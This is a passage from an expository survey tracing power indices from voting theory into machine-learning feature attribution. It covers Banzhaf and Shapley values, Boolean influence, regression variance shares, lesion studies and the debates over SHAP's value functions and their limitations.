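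Both rules are Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, only 18 are simple games. Two others return the same answer for every input. In the remaining 236, changing an input from no to yes can change the output from yes to no. This may happen in a model trained on data, but never in a sensible voting rule.

### Influence on a Boolean function

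Computer scientists reached the Banzhaf measure by studying how a group can toss a fair coin together when some members are dishonest (Ben-Or and Linial, 1985, *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*). Programs that run on many computers at once often need a shared random bit. Each computer can toss its own coin and submit a 0 or a 1, and a rule combines these into one result. A dishonest computer that waits for the others can choose the result whenever it is critical, so a good rule makes every computer unlikely to be critical.

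The influence of input i on a Boolean function f is the probability that flipping i changes the output when all the inputs are independent fair coin tosses:

Infᵢ(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with i flipped)].

O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, credits the idea of influence to Penrose and its rediscovery to Banzhaf. Under a dictatorship, one player has an influence of 1. Majority rule is much safer against cheating in a collective coin toss, and some rules are safer still. Ben-Or and Linial's best-known example divides the players into "tribes" and returns 1 if every member of at least one tribe submits a 1. With 710 tribes of ten, 0 and 1 are almost equally likely, and a cheat who waits to see the other players' choices can change about one toss in 1,000. Under majority rule with as many players, the same cheat could change about one in 106.

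Ben-Or and Linial observed that if 0 and 1 are equally likely, at least one of the n inputs to any rule has an influence of 1/n or more, according to *Every decision tree has an influential variable*. They conjectured that the smallest possible value of the largest influence is of the order of (log n)/n, which the tribes achieve. Kahn, Kalai and Linial later proved this.

For a voting rule, influence equals the Banzhaf measure. Influence is the average absolute value of an input's marginal contributions, while the Banzhaf value is the average with signs included. The two are equal for voting rules because these are monotone, meaning that changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1.

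O'Donnell shows the same thing by writing the function as a polynomial. Let a, b and c be +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the result be +1 or −1 too. The committee is then

f = (−1 + 3a + b + c + ab + ac − bc − abc) / 4.

The coefficients of the single-variable terms a, b and c are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the Banzhaf measures. An input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. For A this is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/16 = 3/4, and for B it is 4/16 = 1/4. The two calculations give the same result for every monotone function, but not for Boolean functions in general.

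The Shapley-Shubik index also belongs to this theory, because Owen's formula expresses it as a player's influence averaged over all probabilities of voting yes. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) gives an example in which the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices differ greatly. With n voters, the majority wins unless the gap between the two sides is smaller than n^(2/3), in which case the first voter decides alone.

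With a million voters, the judge decides whenever the gap between yes and no votes is below 10,000. If the voters toss coins, the gap is typically about 1,000, so the judge almost always decides and has a Banzhaf measure close to 1. The Shapley-Shubik index treats all numbers of yes votes as equally likely, so the gap is below 10,000 only about 1 per cent of the time and the judge's index is about 0.01.

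The judge's low Shapley-Shubik index reflects how little the judge matters when opinion leans even slightly to one side. If each voter favours a motion with probability 0.51, the expected gap is 20,000 and the motion is practically certain to pass, whatever the judge thinks. Kalai had proved earlier that large monotone rules with no built-in bias respond this sharply to small shifts in opinion exactly when every player's Shapley-Shubik index is close to zero. The largest Banzhaf measure does not predict this response, since the judge's is nearly 1 even though the rule responds sharply.

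### When gains and losses cancel

A light with a switch at each end of a hall follows the exclusive-or rule. The light is on if exactly one switch is up. Flipping either switch always changes the light, so each switch has an influence of 1, the highest possible.

| Other switch | Light with this switch down | Light with this switch up | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 1 | +1 |
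| Up | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The Banzhaf value is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because with two players it gives both coalitions the same weight. Both values are zero for these two inputs even though changing either input always changes the result, which is the kind of influence the measures were meant to show.

The two values differ for a light that is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. Each switch contributes +1 to the empty coalition, −1 to each of the two coalitions of one other switch, and +1 to the coalition of the other two. Its Banzhaf value is (1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0. Its Shapley value is 1/3 − 2/6 + 1/3 = 1/3, because efficiency requires the three switches' Shapley values to add up to 1, the output when all the switches are up.

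O'Donnell remarks that this rule is the only one of his standard examples that probably no election has ever used, but it is ordinary in machine learning. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of power indices for explaining models, defines voting games as monotone but allows the games used in explanations to take any value, which can rise or fall as players join. A Banzhaf measure of zero therefore proves that a player is null in a voting game, but in a general model it proves only that the player's gains and losses balance.

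Both averages are valid. The signed average estimates whether a feature tends to raise or lower the output, and the unsigned average estimates how often the feature affects the output. A bank needs the signed average to learn whether owning a home helps applicants, and the unsigned average to learn whether it can stop asking about homes.

### Sharing out a regression

Statisticians had reached the Shapley value by 1980 without reference to voting. In a linear regression, they predict an outcome from a weighted sum of several variables and measure the fit by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains. People who use regressions often ask how much of R² to attribute to each variable. There is a single obvious answer if the variables are uncorrelated, but if they are correlated, the gain in R² from adding a variable depends on which others are already in the model.

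In a 1980 textbook, Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed adding the variables to a regression in every possible order and averaging each variable's gains in R². This average is the variable's Shapley value in a game where the players are the variables and a coalition's value is the R² of a regression using only its variables. Pintér's *Regression games* includes an example with three variables.

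| Variables used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/8 |
| All three | 2/5 |

Averaging over the six orders gives about 0.022 to the first variable, 0.168 to the second and 0.210 to the third, which add up to 2/5. The first variable explains nothing alone, but it receives a small share because it is correlated with the second and helps filter out the part of the second that is unrelated to the outcome.

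Researchers kept reinventing the method. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) lists several versions. Albert Chevan and Michael Sutherland published one in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning", and John Stufken pointed out a year later that it was the Shapley value. David Budescu's "dominance analysis" of 1993 produces the same shares. Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001) started from game theory, because correlated variables can make apparently useful predictors seem to contribute negative amounts. According to Pintér, Lipovetsky and Conklin did not know of the earlier work. Pintér himself overlooks the 1980 textbook and names Chevan and Sutherland as the first.

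A regression game is always monotone, since the best-fitting equation can give a new variable a weight of zero. Pintér also shows that Young's axioms still uniquely determine the Shapley value when they apply only to regression games. In these games, the axioms require that the shares add up to the total fit, that equivalent variables get equal shares, and that a variable that contributes more in one model than in another gets a larger share in the first.

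The main dispute is over variables whose coefficient in the full equation is zero. Suppose house prices depend only on floor area, and the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.6 with floor area. The number of rooms alone then explains 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance in prices. It adds 36 points if entered before floor area and nothing if entered after, so its average share is 18 per cent despite its zero coefficient. Barry Feldman considered this a fault and in 2005 designed an alternative that weights the orders according to the data and always gives such a variable a share of zero.

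Grömping replies that the right answer depends on what causes what. Suppose the two features are occupation and education instead of floor area and rooms, and education raises income only by leading to better-paid occupations. Education also has a weight of zero in the full equation, but anyone deciding whether to spend money on schools would want it to have a share. The correlations can be identical in the two cases, so no formula based on them alone can be right in both. This is a strong reason not to insist on a share of zero for education, though it does not prove that 18 per cent is correct.

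### Lesions and missing features

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. If either of two regions can perform a task alone, damaging one has no effect, and a researcher who studies one region at a time will conclude that neither matters. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed studying many combinations of damage and calculating Shapley values. As *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* explains, the players are the elements of the network, a coalition is the set of elements left intact, and its value is how well the network then performs.

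If two regions are interchangeable, performance is 0 when both are damaged and 1 otherwise. Each region contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 1/2. Keinan and colleagues tested the method on a computer model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of a brain. They cited *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* and Banzhaf's 1965 article, so the voting indices had some influence on this line of work.

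Researchers have since used the method on much larger systems. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* treats 150 brain areas as players, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* treats every neuron and connection of a small artificial network as a player. Nobody can test every combination at this scale. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* uses 1,000 random orders for each region in a model of communication between brain regions, and gets practically the same results with 10,000.

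Eytan Ruppin, one of Keinan's co-authors, applied the idea to machine learning. In *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value* (2005), Cohen, Dror and Ruppin aimed to choose the features that make a classifier most accurate. A journal article, *Feature selection via coalitional game theory*, followed in 2007. The players are the features, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a classifier trained on those features alone, measured on examples not used in training. The empty coalition's value is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

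This value function gives both switches credit in the exclusive-or example. Someone who sees one switch or neither has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly whether the light is on, while someone who sees both is always right. The value is therefore 1/2 for every coalition except the full one, whose value is 1, and each switch gets a Shapley value of 1/4. The earlier calculation gave zero because it used the light itself as the value.

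Cohen and colleagues estimated the contributions by sampling orders, each limited to a random group of 3 to 20 features. Their more successful version starts with all the features, then repeatedly drops those with the smallest contributions and recalculates the rest. On seven datasets with 278 to 20,000 features, it had the best or joint best accuracy on five and the second best on the other two.

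This version had its widest lead over competing methods on heart-rhythm data. A decision tree using all 278 features classified 76.4 per cent of the test cases correctly, while one using the 21 surviving features classified 84.2 per cent correctly. The best competing method reached 80 per cent, a difference of only six cases out of 140, so the ranking of methods is less certain than it appears in the table of results. The higher accuracy with fewer features also shows that feature selection, unlike regression on a fixed set of data, is not a monotone game. Extra features can make a negative marginal contribution by leading a classifier to learn accidental patterns.

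### Scores for a single prediction

All these methods measure how important a feature is in general. An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know which features counted in that one decision. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, published a method for this in 2010. The features are again the players. To find a coalition's value, they hold its features at their values in the case being explained, let the other features vary at random, and take the model's average output. They then subtract the average output when all the features vary at random.

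Earlier methods varied one feature at a time, which fails in the same way as damaging one brain region at a time. Suppose an alarm sounds if it detects smoke or heat, and it has detected both. Varying either input alone changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero. With random inputs, the alarm sounds with probability 3/4. Fixing either input at its actual value raises the probability to 1, and then fixing the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

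Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the scores by sampling. For each sample, they drew a random order of the features and a random second case. Features before the one being scored kept their actual values, and features after it took their values from the second case. They ran the model once with the actual value of the feature being scored and once with its value from the second case, and recorded the difference. The average of these differences approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows, and the method works with any kind of model.

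In 2014 they extended the method to models that predict quantities. They also ran a controlled experiment with 122 participants, in which those who saw the explanations understood the model better. Few proposals of this period tested whether explanations helped people, which is a separate question from whether the Shapley value divides the credit correctly.

Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed "quantitative input influence" in 2016 to check automated decisions for discrimination. In their example, a removals company's hiring program receives each applicant's sex and how much they can lift. The two are correlated with each other and with the decisions, so an observer cannot tell from the decisions alone which one the program uses. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore replaced features with independent random values to break the correlation, and recorded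 how the outcome changed. They treated the features as players in a game, where a coalition's value is the change that results from randomising all its members. They combined these values using the Shapley value, which they explicitly borrowed from the study of voting.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on census data to predict whether people had high incomes. It put one young man in the low-income group even though he had reported capital gains of about $14,000, which most people in that group did not have. The scores pointed to his marital status, his position in the household and his education as the reasons, and not to his birth in Vietnam, which he might have suspected.

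Their approach treats correlated features differently from the regression methods. If the hiring program ignored sex, randomising it would never change a decision, so its score would be zero. The method of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold would still give sex a share, as it did to the number of rooms. A score of zero correctly describes how the program works, but it doesn't show whether a lifting test is a fair way to choose staff.

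### Pruning features with the Banzhaf index

Most of this work used the Shapley value, which the explanation method SHAP made widely popular in 2017. Kulynych and Troncoso (2017) instead argued for the Banzhaf index in *Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices*. They considered classifiers with yes-or-no features and measured how often changing a feature would change the decision, counting all combinations of the other features equally. Because most classifiers are not monotone, they ignored the sign of each change. Their index is therefore Boolean influence, and it would give each hall switch a score of 1, where the Banzhaf value gives 0.

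Their main proposal works because the index ignores the sign. A feature whose index is zero never affects the decision, whatever the values of the other features, so it can be removed. Suppose the bank raises its threshold from 4 points to 5, so that its rule becomes [5; 3, 2, 1]. Savings can no longer change any decision, and the bank can stop asking about them. An applicant with a job, a home and savings will then score 5 points instead of 6 but will still get the loan. Because scores can change, removal is safe only if nobody uses the score itself, for example to set the interest rate.

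The guarantee depends on counting every possible combination of features, including ones that never occur in practice. Kulynych and Troncoso also define an index that uses only the combinations in a dataset. This index better describes how the classifier behaves on ordinary cases, but a feature that scores zero on it could still affect some future case.

They suggest that the full index could also help against attackers, since someone trying to flip a decision has little use for features with low scores. This is less convincing, because the index is an average over combinations of features and an attacker needs only one combination that works. A feature that matters in one combination out of a million has a negligible index, but changing it is enough to flip the decision if that combination comes up.

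Their experiment used data from 267 heart scans, each reduced to 22 yes-or-no features. They trained a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons on 187 of the scans, and it classified 86 per cent of the other 80 correctly. With 22 features there are about 4.2 million combinations, few enough to calculate the indices exactly. They compared these indices with the network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes when a feature changes slightly. The size of each feature's gradient, averaged over the data, almost matched its exact index.

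Kulynych and Troncoso contrast this with voting games. The gradients of a linear classifier are its weights, and Banzhaf introduced his index because weights can be a bad guide to power. In the bank's original rule, the gradients are in the ratio 3:2:1 and the influences 3:1:1. Penrose's approximation for large assemblies, in which power comes close to weight when there are many members and none dominates, may explain why gradients and influences match in the larger model. Twenty-two features may be enough for the approximation to hold, but a neural network is not a weighted vote, and one dataset is not enough to settle the question. If the two matched more widely, gradients could be used to rank features with far less computation.

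Gradients could not replace the index for pruning, because a small average gradient does not prove that a feature never matters. The exact index can prove this, but the time needed to compute it doubles with each added feature. The fast methods for voting games work only for linear classifiers with non-negative integer weights, and sampling cannot distinguish a feature that never matters from one that very rarely does. Kulynych and Troncoso did not report removing any features from their network, so their experiment tested the index only as a way to rank features.

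## SHAP and the meaning of an absent feature, since 2017

By 2017 there were many methods for explaining a single prediction, and little guidance on how they were related or which to choose. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six of them produce explanations of the same form. Each starts from a base value and adds a score for every feature that is present:

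g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent.

Three of the six already used the Shapley value: Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and the quantitative input influence of Datta, Sen and Zick. Of the other three, LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation start from a neural network's output and pass credit back through its layers to the inputs.

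Lundberg and Lee argued that the Shapley value is the only method of this form that has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, missingness gives an absent feature a score of zero, and consistency is essentially Young's strong monotonicity. They concluded that any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. They called their version SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

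They also surveyed online workers. In one survey, 30 people read about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The 30 people then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other survey, 52 people divided $5 among three men, who as a group had earned $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men had answered five, four and zero questions correctly. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1 point, and gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

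The meaning of absence is obvious in both stories, because a patient without a fever and a man who answers nothing correctly are both ordinary cases. In most models, it is not obvious what an absent feature means.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

A committee can vote without C's support, because a member who does not join the yes side counts as a no. The bank's classifier needs a value for every feature. Entering 0 for home ownership means that the applicant has no home, which is different from not knowing. Anyone who wants Shapley values for a model must therefore decide what the model's output is when only some features are present. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular choices:

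- Baseline: the absent features take their values from one fixed reference case.
- Marginal: the absent features take values drawn from the data without regard to the known features, and the coalition's value is the average output.
- Conditional: the coalition's value is again an average output, but only over cases that share the known values.

If x is the case to explain, S the set of known features, R the rest and b the reference case, the three value functions are

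v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] and v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

The word "marginal" here refers to the distribution of the absent features on their own, and has nothing to do with marginal contributions.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they assumed in their general-purpose algorithm that the features were independent and used the marginal average instead. Much of the later dispute is over whether this shortcut was a flaw or an improvement.

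The bank's classifier shows how much the choice matters. It returns 1, for a loan, when 3a + 2b + c ≥ 4. The applicant has a job, a home and savings, so the input is (1, 1, 1). We can compare two assumptions about absent features. The first is a reference case with none of the three. The second is that all eight combinations of features are equally likely, which makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional averages are the same.

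| Features known | Value, baseline of zeros | Value, uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/8 |
| Job | 0 | 3/4 |
| Home | 0 | 1/2 |
| Savings | 0 | 1/2 |
| Job and home | 1 | 1 |
| Job and savings | 1 | 1 |
| Home and savings | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of zeros, the value function is the committee's voting game, so the scores are the Shapley-Shubik indices. With uniform averaging, the values are probabilities of getting a loan. Learning that the applicant has a job raises the probability by 3/8 if the bank knows nothing else, and by 1/2 in each of the other three cases. The job's SHAP score is therefore

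1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24.

| Feature | Shapley, baseline of zeros | Shapley, uniform averaging | Banzhaf, uniform averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 2/3 | 11/24 | 15/32 |
| Home | 1/6 | 2/24 | 3/32 |
| Savings | 1/6 | 2/24 | 3/32 |
| Total | 1 | 15/24 | 21/32 |

The SHAP scores add up to 15/24, or 5/8, which is the gap between this applicant's result of 1 and the average of 3/8. The Banzhaf values add up to 21/32, slightly more than the gap of 20/32. Replacing the baseline of zeros with uniform averaging also increases the ratio of the job's score to the home's from 4 to 5.5.

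The choice matters even more for an applicant with a home and savings but no job, whom the bank turns down. With a baseline of zeros, every feature scores zero, because the bank would turn down the reference applicant too. With uniform averaging, the missing job scores −11/24, and the home and savings score 1/24 each.

In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and colleagues also average uniformly. They argue that scores built on expected values can rank features wrongly, and they count sufficient feature sets instead.

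### What the axioms mean for a model

In a committee, the voting rule is the value function, so a requirement on one is a requirement on the other. Explaining a model involves a prediction function f and a separate value function v, which someone derives from f by choosing how to treat absent features. The axioms constrain only how the scores depend on v.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the base value. This suits the question of why an applicant did better than average. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the average may not be a result anyone could get. In the bank example, the average is three-eighths of a loan, which no applicant receives.

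Additivity means that if a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score is the average of its scores in the two. This is useful for random forests, which average many decision trees. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall if its contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature if learning its value never changes the expected output. A feature the model never uses can still get a nonzero score, because learning its value may reveal something about other features.

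Researchers have disagreed about how symmetry applies to SHAP scores. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is either 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 in 90 per cent of cases, and the second, independently, in 10 per cent. If both are 2, their SHAP scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call such a result a violation of symmetry, since f treats both features alike and they have the same value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual result. Their reply is convincing, because a value shared by 90 per cent of cases does little to explain why this case is different.

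Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in the 2017 theorem. It omits symmetry as redundant, but it holds only if symmetry is included. Suppose a method always adds the bank's features in the order job, home, savings, and scores each feature by its marginal contribution. With a baseline of zeros, the home scores 1 and the others score 0. This method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but is not the Shapley value.

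A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the value function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms that refer to f itself. One of these requires, for instance, that a temperature's score stay the same when the units change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But their theorem also takes the reference case as given. If the reference applicant has a job but no home or savings, the job's score for the applicant with all three falls from 2/3 to 0, and the home and savings get 1/2 each.

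Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. Comparing a rejected applicant with a reference case of the same age keeps age out of the explanation and directs it to things the applicant can change, such as not having a diploma. They concede that choosing a baseline takes thought and that sometimes no single one is compelling. In that case they suggest averaging over many, which gives the marginal version.

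### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The marginal and conditional versions can differ when features are correlated. Suppose the bank again uses a threshold of 5 points, so that it lends only to applicants with both a job and a home. Half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half own a home. The homeowners are exactly the applicants who have savings. The scores for an applicant with a job, a home and savings are as follows.

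| Value function | Job | Home | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Marginal | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Under the conditional version, savings get as much credit as the home. If the bank knows only that an applicant has savings, it can infer that the applicant has a home, so the expected result rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Savings are a null player in [5; 3, 2, 1] but not in the game defined by the conditional average.

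Sundararajan and Najmi consider credit for unused features a serious problem for fairness checks, because a conditional score can make a program appear to use a forbidden feature when it does not. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional scores of those seven were not zero.

They found a second problem with taking conditional averages directly from the training data. Exact measurements are often unique to one patient. When they are, learning any one measurement identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten scores identical. Treating nearby measurements as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend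 on how close two measurements must be to count as equal.

Their example of a failure of additivity is weaker. They take two functions, y² and x, and score each with the feature it contains as the only player. When both features equal 5, y gets about 22.5 in the first function and nothing in the second, but 13.25 in their sum. If both features are players in both games, y gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The discrepancy comes from changing the list of players, so it is another result of giving credit to unused features.

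### Observing a feature or setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, then at Amazon, traced the disagreement to the difference between observing a value and setting it. A doctor who sees that a patient has yellow fingers can infer a higher risk of lung cancer, because smoking causes both, but painting someone's fingers yellow does not raise the risk. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, E[Y | X = x] is the expected value of Y after observing that X equals x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the expected value after setting X to x.

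They argue that explaining a program means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the same features in the outside world. Setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

which is the marginal value function. On this view, the shortcut in Lundberg and Lee's software was right and their definition was wrong. In the simplest example, f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At the input (1, 1), the conditional scores are 1/4 each, while the marginal scores are 1/2 for the first feature and 0 for the one the program ignores.

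Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models, some with random weights on simulated data and others trained on smartphone measurements, and compared each feature's score with the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores were closer to this product. But in a linear model the product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, however the features are correlated, so the experiments used the marginal Shapley value as the standard for judging itself.

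Supporters of the conditional version object that the marginal version tests the model on cases that do not occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional scores, warns that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) adds that, of all estimates of the prediction based on the known features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error.

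Suppose a second bank lends to applicants with a job and savings, and ignores whether they own a home. Since homeowners are exactly the people with savings, the two banks make the same decision about every real applicant, and the conditional scores are the same at both. The marginal scores give 3/8 to the home and nothing to savings at the first bank, and the reverse at the second. This difference comes entirely from how each bank's program would treat nonexistent applicants who have a home but no savings, or savings but no home.

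Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. An auditor who wants to know whether a program uses a forbidden feature needs the marginal scores, because the conditional scores are the same for both banks. Conditional scores are more useful to someone who suspects that a lender is using postcodes as a substitute for race, since race can receive a nonzero score even if it is not an input. Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not determine which version to use, because each is the Shapley value of a different game.

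The marginal version also has two forms, which differ in whether they preserve the correlations among the absent features. Janzing and colleagues draw the absent features together, while Datta, Sen and Zick draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which f = x₁ × x₂ and the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The average output is 1/2 with features drawn together and 1/4 with features drawn separately. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores therefore add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

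### Duplicates, products and users

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal scores a catch-22. Marginal scores depend on how a model treats cases unlike any in its training data. For example, if a dataset includes the product of two features as a third feature, drawing the third separately almost always produces an impossible case. Other researchers had shown how to exploit this by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP's software generated, so the explanations made the models look fair.

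Conditional scores avoid impossible cases but depend on which features are listed. For the bank that requires a job and a home, the job and the home each score 3/8 if savings are not listed. Suppose savings are then added, although applicants have them exactly when they have a home and they never affect a decision. The job's score rises to 5/12 and the home's falls to 1/6. The home and savings together score 1/3, less than the home scored alone. Two auditors of the same program could therefore reach different conclusions because one listed an extra column of data.

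One reply is to restrict the orders in which features can join. Christopher Frye and co-authors proposed in 2019 that causes join before their effects. If people save because they own a home, only the three orders in which the home precedes savings count. With equal weights on these orders, savings get nothing and the home gets 1/3. The job still gets 5/12, however, so the duplicate still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues also consider it a significant limitation that such scores depend on how much one knows about causes.

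Another reply is to treat duplicates as one player. If home and savings join, the group gets 3/8 and the job gets 3/8, as if savings were not on the list. Naudot and colleagues also describe the Owen value, named after Guillermo Owen, which applies the Shapley value first between groups and then within them. It gives 3/8 to the job and 3/16 each to the home and savings. Grouping works well for exact duplicates. With partial correlations, someone has to decide which features belong together, and Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable.

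Kumar and colleagues also object to additivity, which seems natural for models that add up their features but less so for others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and their values are 1 and 100. The output is 100, and each feature gets a score of 50. An equal split is defensible, because the expected output is zero until both values are known. But the scores don't show how the output would change if either value changed slightly. Adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output by 100, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 1.

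Their remaining doubts are about how people use the scores. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. These findings are compatible with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's experiment, in which explanations improved people's understanding of a model, because understanding a model is a different task from catching its mistakes.

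### What a score cannot reveal about small changes

A feature can have a positive score even when lowering its value would raise the output, although many people assume that a positive score means the output rises with the feature. For example, a patient with both symptoms has a sickness score of 2, and each symptom gets +1, but curing either one alone would raise the sickness score to 5.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem extends to every method that satisfies efficiency and a form of additivity, including SHAP. Their theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to combine arbitrary behaviour near the case in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks can.

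The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature, such as income. Efficiency then requires the score to be the model's output for this applicant minus its average output. If the output is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income scores 0.1. Near this applicant's income, one model's output could rise with income while another's falls. Both models can still average 0.5 if their outputs for much richer or poorer people are adjusted to compensate. Income scores 0.1 in both models, so we can't tell from the score whether a pay rise would help. Additivity extends the argument to models with many features, because in a sum of single-feature functions each feature's score depends only on its own function.

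Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose a rule uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls. If the rule is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every rising model, it is right at most 20 per cent of the time for some falling models. Guessing "rising" 80 per cent of the time, without looking at the score, would do just as well.

A worst-case guarantee might not matter in practice, so they also looked at averages. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain conditions the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used SHAP to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP did little better than guessing, though simpler methods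 such as gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the scores do show the direction of change, or to features with only a few possible values, such as the bank's. It also does not address the question SHAP was designed to answer, which is how to divide the difference between one prediction and the average. But applicants who ask what to change, and auditors who ask whether a feature matters, are asking different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with different values of the feature, which is sensible when one can run the model freely.

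*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the theorem relies on complex functions and offers no solution. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. It somewhat overstates the contrast in complexity, since Bilodeau and colleagues also use simple counterexamples. Group scores can describe joint effects better, but each is still one number measured from a base value, so it does not necessarily show which way the output would move.

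### Causes among the features

Janzing and colleagues deliberately ignored causal relations in the outside world. Other researchers think an explanation should include them, much as Grömping argued for education and income in regressions. The word "interventional" is now used for both approaches. Kumar and colleagues use it for setting some of a program's inputs while the others keep their usual distribution. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), it means drawing the absent features from the distribution that would result, given the causal relations in the data, if someone set the known features.

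The dispute was still open in 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues reject both versions, arguing that marginal scores miss a feature's indirect effects and that conditional scores can assign a cause's credit to its effect.

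Their method needs a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their example, X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus another such number, and the model returns the larger of the two. X₁ therefore affects the output both directly and through X₂. They compare the input (1, 2) with (0, 0).

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros, ignoring the causal graph | 1/2 | 3/2 |
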